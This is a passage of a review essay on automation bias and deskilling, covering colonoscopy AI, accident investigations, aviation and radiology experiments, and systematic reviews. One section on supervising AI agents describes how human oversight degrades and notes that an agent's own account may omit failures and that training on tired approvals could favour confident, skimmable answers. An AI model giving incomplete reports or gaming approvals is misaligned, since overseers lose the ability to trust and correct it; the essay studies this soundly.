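Bainbridge cited research comparing experienced operators with beginners, but none that followed the same people as their skills faded. Colonoscopy has since provided a closer test. Like a CCTV operator, the doctor watches video from a camera, in this case one guided through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still sees the whole image, like Macnish's unblinkered operator.

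Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. They compared unassisted examinations from the period of about three months before the introduction with those from about three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

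The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to the software was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies this study as the only direct evidence it found that doctors lose skill in this way, but also lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

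One possible cause was Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

The assisted examinations also give reason to doubt that lost skill explains the decline. In earlier trials, such software increased detection by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before its introduction, although the difference was not statistically significant. A change in the patients could explain why detection fell both with and without the software. Lost skill could explain both declines only if it had also cancelled out the software's benefit.

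After the software was introduced, the doctors still performed nearly half their examinations without it, which is far more practice than Bainbridge's short spell in each shift. If the software did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off, rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on the software makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

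In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) examined whether any such effect lasts. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

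| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but they showed no lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients. In the last phase the Norwegian doctors no longer used the software at all, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary.

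The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss. It did not count the smallest growths, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group also had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a decline. Even a temporary lapse would matter in a control room, because operators who use software every week still have to manage without it when it fails.

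### What accident investigators found

In a 2017 reassessment with the same main title as Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch compared her claims with later accidents. He had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he describes.

One accident closely matches her account of an operator taking over. The senior officers of a cruise ship chose unsuitable settings for its automatic steering, and the ship began to wander. They handed over to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the turns grew larger, he switched to manual steering and made them larger still. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

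In 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours, the operators believed that the alarms came from a gap in the flow of oil, which they could close by raising the pressure. They restarted the pumps twice, sending more oil through the break. Their supervisors made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that this could happen if supervisors do not keep their own knowledge fresh. The operators learned of the rupture only when an employee at the site told them. CCTV operators also have to interpret alarms from places they can't visit, although an officer on the street can often correct them sooner.

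Strauch adds another irony, that automation can hide an operator's existing weaknesses. In 1994, an airliner crashed near Columbus, Ohio, after its captain let the speed fall too low. He had previously failed two flight tests, but he usually let the autopilot fly the approach to the runway, which on that aircraft left him only the speed to control. Software that is nearly always right could similarly hide that an operator is bad at comparing faces.

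Companies have not fully adopted Bainbridge's remedies, partly because training costs money and brings in no revenue. Strauch describes an airline that told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. One of its aircraft crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after the pilots failed to notice that the automatic system was no longer controlling their speed.

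These cases show how Bainbridge's ironies can cause accidents, but not how often they do, because investigators don't write reports about the crashes that automation prevented. A study that Strauch cites provides some experimental support. Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

Strauch also acknowledges that flying has become much safer. In 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, its most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. He attributes some of the improvement to automatic warnings about high ground and nearby aircraft. Automation can therefore make a system safer while making the operator's remaining work harder. Airlines also learn from detailed investigations of their failures, which police forces can rarely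 do when a camera misses someone.

### Is human variability a fault?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that responding with more training and stricter procedures treats people as unreliable machine parts. They argue that the study of people at work has too often tried to eliminate variation in what workers do, even though systems function only because workers adapt. Designers and managers have to imagine the work in advance, and the real work always differs from what they imagined.

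In one of their examples, new monitoring equipment did not show anaesthetic teams what they needed during heart surgery, so the teams devised an elaborate routine for rearranging the display before each operation. If they had followed the designers' plan, they would have found it harder to respond to rapid changes in blood pressure.

Hollnagel and Dekker also point to the assumption, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the others. Macnish's division of labour can be criticised for relying on this assumption. When software takes over the filtering, the operator has to decide what to do without the knowledge a person would have gained by filtering.

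Their defence of variability is less convincing when operators choose whom to suspect. The anaesthetic teams shared a goal and varied how they achieved it. The operators whom Norris and Armstrong observed paid more attention to young and black people, often for no obvious reason. A police force could let operators vary how they investigate an alert, for example by checking another camera or asking a nearby officer, without letting them decide that some groups deserve more suspicion. Adaptation can also go wrong, as it did when the ship's mate took the wheel. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation needs limits, but they want managers to find out why people work as they do before setting those limits.

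### Supervising AI agents

Bainbridge's argument also applies to people who supervise AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent might edit files, run code or make a payment, and ask its user to approve some of these actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

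An AI agent can produce plans and intermediate results faster than its user can read them, and it may repeatedly ask for permission to continue. The user may get tired and stop examining each request. Experienced programmers may take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they may also lose the skill they need to judge it.

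A face-matching operator has two original pictures to compare, but an agent's supervisor may have only the agent's own account of what it did, which can leave out failures. An investigator who asked an agent to search a week of footage and received a summary would have to go back to the footage to check whether the agent had missed anything.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't report observing one. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed answers, training could produce more such answers, which would make careless approval more likely.

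Some of their remedies resemble Bainbridge's, such as regular work without AI. They also propose that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's, take turns with colleagues, and face occasional planted errors that test whether they are paying attention. Planted errors could cause the distrust Bainbridge feared if supervisors took them for real failures. Employers could also track how quickly supervisors approve requests, but Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is itself workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance.

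They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because a tired supervisor may not read them closely and a wrong explanation can make a bad decision seem sound.

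The evidence is stronger for fatigue and shortcuts than for lasting damage. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise it over long periods. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss of skill, but its doctors examined every patient themselves even when the software was on, so they got much more practice than people who let an agent do the whole task.

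## How often do operators miss or follow a machine's errors?

Bainbridge explained why operators would struggle to catch a machine's mistakes, but she did not measure how often they fail. Researchers began measuring this in the late 1980s, mostly in aviation. They typically gave people a simulated task and an automated aid, made the aid fail a few times, and counted how many failures people caught. They tested for omission errors by having the aid fail to report a problem, and for commission errors by having it give a false warning.

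Participants in the early experiments had a job similar to a surveillance operator's, although none of the experiments used surveillance cameras. A machine picked out events on a display, and participants also had access to the evidence needed to check whether the machine was right.

### Missing what the machine misses

One of the first experiments found almost no harm. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. For half the students, a computer displayed a message when this happened, but it failed to do so for two of the 24 occurrences, one early in the session and one near the end.

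The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 events it missed, and the 20 without it caught 36. The experiment was small, but it makes a very big effect unlikely. If the 40 observations in each group are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points worse with the aid to 11 points better.

The aid did make students slower to notice its first failure. They took 28 seconds on average, compared with 14 for students without it. By the last failure, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This pattern, in which people respond worst to the first failure after a period of good performance, is called the first-failure effect.

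The delay did little harm in this experiment because each event stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. A person on a street can walk out of view in less time than the aided students took to notice the first failure.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found a much larger effect when people had other work to do. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, forty people steered toward a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one.

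For some participants, the system consistently detected either about 88 or about 56 per cent of malfunctions. For others, its detection rate alternated between these levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions the system missed when its detection rate was constant, compared with 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

When other participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly 97 per cent of the failures, whether or not the reliability varied. The competing tasks therefore accounted for the difference. This may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little harm, since their students only had to watch the radar and respond to what they saw. The researchers had also stressed that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and they suggested that this kept the students motivated.

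A control-room operator usually has competing tasks. Macnish's unblinkered operator has to check alerts but is also free to watch every camera. He can therefore spot what the software missed, but he has more to attend to.

This effect occurs even when failures are rare. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made an automated system fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks caught this failure less often than people watching the same gauges without automation caught a malfunction. The people doing several tasks were also more likely to catch the failure if it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well in both periods.

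### Looking without noticing

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers who used an aid that warned them of conflicts, in which aircraft were likely to come too close together. The aid improved their performance when it worked. When the aid missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked unaided. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often.

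Putting automated information where operators are already looking may not be enough to make them notice a problem. Duley and colleagues (1997) placed the engine gauges on top of the display that participants used for steering. Participants still caught fewer malfunctions when the gauges were automated than when they monitored them by hand.

A police force could design its control room to place each alert beside the live video, or use eye tracking to confirm that operators look at it. Neither measure would show that an operator had compared the alert with the evidence.

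### Following a false instruction

Pilots can also act on a machine's mistake even when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), airline crews dealt with a simulated engine emergency in which the signs conflicted. Some used a paper checklist, and others used an automatic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. Of the crews with the automatic checklist, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper.

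Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives these percentages without the number of crews, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is. If four crews had used each checklist, there would have been three wrong shutdowns with one and one with the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. If 40 crews had used each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

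In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested professional pilots in a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and missed 55 per cent of the automation failures that no alert announced. On one flight, the computer displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before they flew of five other signs of an engine fire, and none of these was present.

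According to the study, every pilot shut down the engine, although Aviation Today says "virtually all" did. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

When explaining their decision, 67 per cent of the pilots recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. They may have sincerely believed that they had checked, since a real fire would normally have produced those signs.

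A surveillance operator who has approved a false match might wrongly tell an investigator that the two faces had the same scar, because he expects a correct match to have one. Even an honest account might not reveal the error, so the investigator would need the original images to find out whether the operator had good grounds for his decision.

### What the aid gained and lost

The experiments with pilots show that people follow false instructions, but not whether they would have done better without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that allows this comparison. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, half with an automated aid and half without. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched a map, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone.

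Skitka told the students who had the aid that it was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for six, and a false instruction for six. Students could detect every mistake by checking the instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions (65 per cent). Nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

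The aid nevertheless improved the students' total score. The table combines the averages in Skitka's report. Students without the aid had no false instructions to follow, so their total includes full credit for those six events.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
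| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If students had behaved the same way at other failure rates, and the aid's failures had remained an even mix of missed events and false instructions, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

This calculation gives every error the same weight, which is often unreasonable. If each commission error did three times as much harm as a missed event, the students would have done better without the aid. Deciding whether police should use a surveillance system likewise requires weighing the harm from each kind of error, not just counting correct decisions.

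Students who had the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and they rated the task as equally difficult. The aid alerted them to 94 per cent of events, but on average they thought it alerted them to only 81 per cent. Doubts about a machine's reliability are therefore not enough to make people check it.

The unprompted events may exaggerate the difference between this experiment and Thackray and Touchstone's. A gauge returned to its normal range after ten seconds, so a student who was slow to look would miss the problem. The students in the radar experiment had 90 seconds, and many would have missed the computer's first failure with only ten.

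### Does a second person help?

Adding another person did not solve the problem in a second experiment in Skitka's report. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, the participants missed 1.85 of six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. Pairs did not perform significantly better than people working alone. Two people who each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error would together catch 75 per cent of errors, but a pair can do much worse if both accept the same prompt or each expects the other to check.

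In live facial recognition, the engagement officer checks the match after the operator. This second check could be more useful if the officer judged the images before learning what the operator thought, because the two decisions would be more independent. The students' experiment did not test the effect of hearing another person's decision first, and the officer on the street has an advantage over the co-pilots because he can see the person and ask questions.

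### Good advice and bad advice

An aid's effect on a decision can depend on whether its advice is right. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this with pilots whose simulated aircraft had ice on the wings or tail. Ice in either place can make an aircraft stall, but the correct response to one kind of stall can make the other worse. The pilots therefore had to identify the problem quickly, often from ambiguous signs.

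An aid that correctly identified icing helped pilots avoid a stall, but when it was wrong, they stalled more often than pilots who had no aid. The pilots had good reason to use it because the decision was difficult and they had little time, but the same conditions made its mistakes hard to detect.

Some of the clearest evidence outside aviation comes from breast screening. Specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that may contain cancer, and the reader decides whether each mark matters. The software is meant to help readers notice cancers they might overlook, so an unmarked area should not reassure them.

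Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 60 sets of images to 20 readers with the output of cancer-detection software and to 19 other readers without it. Half the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had marked incorrectly or not at all. Readers without the software's output found 46 per cent of the unmarked cancers, while readers with it found 21 per cent.

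The unaided readers missed more than half of these cancers, which suggests that the images the software got wrong were also difficult for people. A person checking a machine's work catches fewer errors when the same cases are hard for both. Face-matching software could pose the same problem, since people may also confuse the lookalikes that it mismatches.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reported that cancer-detection software had helped some readers with some cases and hindered others. Earlier studies had found that the software was useful or made no difference on average. An average effect of zero can conceal both outcomes, because cancers that readers find with the software's help can offset those they miss because of it.

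Readers showed these effects even when they said they mistrusted the software. Alberdi and colleagues therefore object to calling every such error complacency, because that blames the reader for being careless. A reader may examine every image carefully but still require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman if the software hasn't marked the suspicious area.

The evidence that false marks caused readers to recall healthy women was much weaker. This may be because the software marked so many harmless areas that readers became used to dismissing its marks. They also had to decide what each mark meant, whereas the false message in the pilots' simulator named a specific emergency.

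Later research found a stronger effect when the computer suggested a diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with advice that appeared to come from AI, and wrong advice significantly reduced their accuracy. The form of an alert may therefore affect how people respond. An operator might find it easier to reject a box around an unusual movement than a message identifying someone as wanted by the police.

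### Does experience protect operators?

The pilots in the simulator, the controllers at the radar and the readers in breast screening were all professionals, and they made the same kinds of errors as the students, despite having more skill and more reason to take their work seriously. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both beginners and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

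Experience may help in some tasks but not in others. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow it. The experts' own judgement probably gave them a better reason to disagree. In Mosier's aviation research, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Years of flights on which the automation worked may have taught them that they rarely needed to check it.

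An experienced surveillance operator may be better at comparing faces than a recruit, but he has also seen more correct alerts. If a police force tested him only on unaided face comparisons, it would measure his skill but not the effect of seeing those alerts. It would also have to test how he responds when the software gives him the wrong answer.

### From the simulator to the control room

These experiments give good evidence that an automated aid can cause errors people would not otherwise make. Skitka's comparison is especially strong because both groups faced the same unprompted events, and the gap between 41 and 3 per cent is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The exact percentages are much less certain outside the laboratory.

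A study with few participants can detect only a large effect, and its estimate may be far from the true value. Showing each participant many failures provides more data, but it doesn't make a sample of 40 people representative of operators. When each pilot sees only one false fire message, the experiment also can't separate the effect of automation in general from the effect of that message. The pilots may have obeyed it partly because they had learned to act quickly when an engine catches fire.

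Researchers also make their machines fail unusually often. About one in 16 prompts in Skitka's first experiment was false, whereas the Essex force's figures from before its pause imply that only about one in 90 alerts was false.

The mammography experiment shows that missing marks can mislead readers, but a clinic also needs to know how often marks are missing before it can decide whether to use the software. In the experiment, readers' detection of cancers fell by 25 percentage points when the software failed to mark them. If the software fails to mark 10 per cent of cancers, that drop lowers detection across all cancers by 2.5 points. If it also helps readers find an extra 3 per cent of the cancers it does mark, the gain is 2.7 points, which slightly outweighs the loss. If it failed to mark half the cancers, the same effects would lower overall detection by 11 points.

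High failure rates may also make participants more careful than real operators. Someone who sees several errors in an hour has a reason to keep checking, whereas an Essex operator might see dozens of correct alerts before the first false one. Participants in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment responded slowly to the first failure, which supports this concern. Laboratory studies could therefore underestimate the share of errors that operators miss.

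Other features of the experiments could lead to overestimates of the error rate. Students know that their mistakes will not hurt anyone, so they may check less carefully than an officer who could stop an innocent person. They also have only a few minutes of practice. But professional pilots obeyed the false fire message too, so a lack of skill or seriousness cannot explain all the errors.

The two tasks also differ in how people can check the aid. Skitka's students only had to look at their instruments, which were always right. A face-matching operator already has two pictures in view, which should make it harder to approve an alert without looking at the evidence, but the pictures may not show clearly whether the faces match. The rate at which students followed false instructions therefore cannot serve as an estimate of how often operators approve false matches.

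Field tests could provide better estimates, and Thackray and Touchstone thought that long studies with rare failures might be necessary. But researchers would need nearly 100 false alerts to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of them operators catch. At the rate of false alerts Essex reported before its pause, they would have to collect about 8,500 alerts in total, some 24 times as many as the force had recorded. They could plant false alerts to speed up the work, but they would then have to prevent officers from stopping anyone because of them.

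## What do the systematic reviews show, and what explains automation bias?

Most of these experiments used one task, one machine and a few dozen people, so none of them can show how large automation bias usually is. A systematic review is meant to address this by collecting every study that meets criteria set in advance. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviews research from several fields, with a focus on health care. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the counts behind the results.

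### Combining four studies

Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010 for studies of people using automated decision support. She accepted papers from any field and year if they were in English and measured how people used the automation. The search found 13,821 papers, excluding duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts left 467, of which 119 were selected for full reading. The final 74 included ten that she found through citations or personal contact. Thirty of the 74 concerned health care and 26 aviation. To test the selection, a second reader screened a sample of 100 abstracts and picked all 13 that the first reader had chosen, plus four others.

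The studies measured reliance in too many ways for Goddard to combine them all. She pooled four that used similar methods and scored high for quality. In the studies by Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), people interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, either alone or with a computer's mistaken interpretation. In Sowan's study (2006), nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders.

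| Study | Errors with the computer's wrong output | Errors without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Combined | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The risk ratio is the error rate with the computer's output divided by the error rate without it. The combined figure, an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies, means that wrong output made an error 26 per cent more likely, not that 26 per cent of people followed the computer. The error rate rose from 42 to 54 per cent, or about one extra error for every eight or nine cases. Most of the errors would probably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard.

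The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 1.44, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the calculation treats every decision as independent, and only 30 doctors made all 360 decisions in Tsai's study, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Sowan's study also fits the analysis poorly, because the nurses were checking an order rather than taking advice. And four studies are too few to show whether researchers who found no effect left their results unpublished.

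Goddard considers "negative consultations", in which someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the machine, the clearest measure of automation bias. Other people who give a wrong answer after wrong advice may have been wrong already. Negative consultations made up 6 to 11 per cent of cases in four studies that recorded them. These percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the machine helped, so they do not measure how often people follow bad advice.

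The same studies also recorded gains. In Friedman's study (1999), doctors changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 6 per cent of cases, but found the correct one with the computer's help in 12 per cent. In Westbrook's (2005), the share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 per cent even though clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 7 per cent of cases, so they must have corrected a wrong answer in about 28 per cent, four times as many.

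### How hard is the advice to check?

The early experiments with engine gauges suggested that people miss a machine's failures mainly when they have other work to do. But in three of the four studies Goddard pooled, participants had only one task. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined this discrepancy in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), a review that compared health care with human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Of the 40 studies they selected from 890 papers, only six came from health care.

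*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that automation bias depends more on mental load than on having several tasks. Much of that load comes from checking whether the machine is right. The harder this is to check, the more likely people are to trust the machine when they should not.

A student in Skitka's flying experiment could check a prompt by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor who wants to check a computer's reading of an ECG has to do the whole job of reading the ECG. That job is no easier when the doctor has no other task.

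Surveillance alerts can be hard to check for different reasons. To check an alert about an abandoned bag, an operator may have to search earlier footage for its owner, which takes time but usually shows whether the bag was abandoned. An operator can compare two faces in seconds but may still not know whether they belong to the same person.

A later experiment complicates the idea that mental load causes automation bias. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system that could warn of mistakes. Correct alerts reduced omission errors by between 38 and 47 per cent, depending on the type of task, and incorrect decision support increased them by between 24 and 33 per cent. The students also accepted false alerts more than half the time. But they were no more biased when the task was complex or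 when someone interrupted them.

The researchers also looked for signs that overloaded students made more omission errors, but the students who made these errors had experienced less mental load than the others. They may have had plenty of capacity to check but put too little effort into it. Difficulty can therefore discourage people from starting to check, even when they could handle checking.

### Experiments with AI advice

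Romeo and Conti searched four databases for experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2015 and April 2025. They added others from reference lists and their own files. The 35 studies they selected had 19,774 participants, but 9,000 of them were in one experiment by Horowitz and Kahn on identifying aircraft. Many of the studies of medical specialists were very small, and one tested only nine radiologists.

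The study designs varied widely, and Romeo and Conti did not calculate a pooled figure. The most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so their review cannot show how common the problem is among people who use AI in general. They also count complacency as automation bias, whereas Goddard tries to keep the two separate.

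In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
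| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. It is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy was caused by wrong advice, because the radiologists never rated the same mammograms without advice. Correct advice may have raised the accuracy in the first column, and the mammograms with wrong advice may have been harder. But the groups were about equally accurate when the advice was correct, so the gap between them when it was wrong shows that experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice.

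In 2018, Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern among 30 doctors reading ECGs. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other doctors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the change in each person's judgement more directly. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Their accuracy improved overall, but in 7 per cent of cases a misleading AI estimate led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. That rate is within the range Goddard found in older studies of very different software.

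The experts in the pathology study assessed half the images under time pressure. The pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, an effect that counting mistakes would have missed.

Training doctors about AI may not prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by José Daniel Sánchez, describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians who had studied how to use such systems. Sánchez cautions that such evidence comes from single studies or from designs with limitations, and does not establish the size of the effect.

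People may also fail to notice that an AI has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

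Doctors make such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm and prevent clots.

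AI assistance can still improve screening overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings. They did 44 per cent less reading, and healthy women were no more likely to receive a false alarm. The trial measured the combined effect of the AI's good and bad advice, whereas Dratsch's experiment deliberately supplied wrong advice in almost a quarter of cases.

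### Why do people rely on a machine too much?

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a summary for health care workers, draws its explanations from the earlier reviews. The first is that people tend to choose whatever demands the least thought, which psychologists call the "cognitive miser" hypothesis. It fits the medical students who made omission errors while under little mental load. It also fits an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people used an AI to select job candidates, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions.

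But laziness cannot explain every case. As the breast-screening research suggested, even a careful reader may be swayed by the software's silence.

People may give a machine's answer extra weight because they believe the machine is better at the task than they are. Goddard cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants began with more faith in an automated aid than in a human one. In a financial game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, people relied on advice labelled as coming from AI even when it contradicted other information they had. Duan and colleagues found that people may transfer trust from one AI system to another, although they rarely assume that one person is reliable because another was. An operator whose old software worked well might therefore trust its replacement before seeing how it performs.

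This belief is not the whole explanation, because sceptics also follow machines' advice. Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians advice on chest X-rays and varied whether it seemed to come from an AI or a person. The radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. The breast-screening readers in Alberdi's study also followed software that they said they mistrusted. People can have a low opinion of a machine and still find a particular suggestion hard to ignore. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their final judgement toward it.

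Another explanation is that people share responsibility with the machine, much as members of a team may each do less because others are there. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians may hand the decision over to the machine, reportedly most of all when it advises that a case is normal. That pattern does not prove the explanation, because a doctor who only wants to save effort has the same reason to stop looking when the machine finds nothing. In Kupfer's experiment, which tested the explanation more directly, emphasising people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. This counts against the explanation, although the instructions may have failed to make people feel responsible.

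*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* instead explains automation bias mainly by attention. It argues that complacency and automation bias overlap because both involve attending too little to the evidence. A person may look elsewhere, as when a driver stops watching the road, or look at the right place without taking in what is there. This explains why the controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less often, and why even experts are vulnerable.

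Inattention explains omission errors better than it explains commission errors. An operator who never looks at a camera feed will miss the theft it shows. But an operator who studies two faces for a minute and then accepts the software's wrong match has paid attention, so trust in the software or anchoring on its answer is a more likely cause. These causes can also combine, since a busy operator who trusts the software may decide that a quick glance is enough and then see what he expects to see.

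### Is it irrational to trust the machine?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000) challenges the impression these explanations can give that reliance is a weakness. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who monitors several instruments cannot look at all of them continuously. The best strategy is to look often at those likely to fail and seldom at those that hardly ever do, so even a perfect monitor will sometimes miss a failure in a reliable instrument. To show complacency, researchers would have to calculate how often the person should have looked and show that he looked less often than that.

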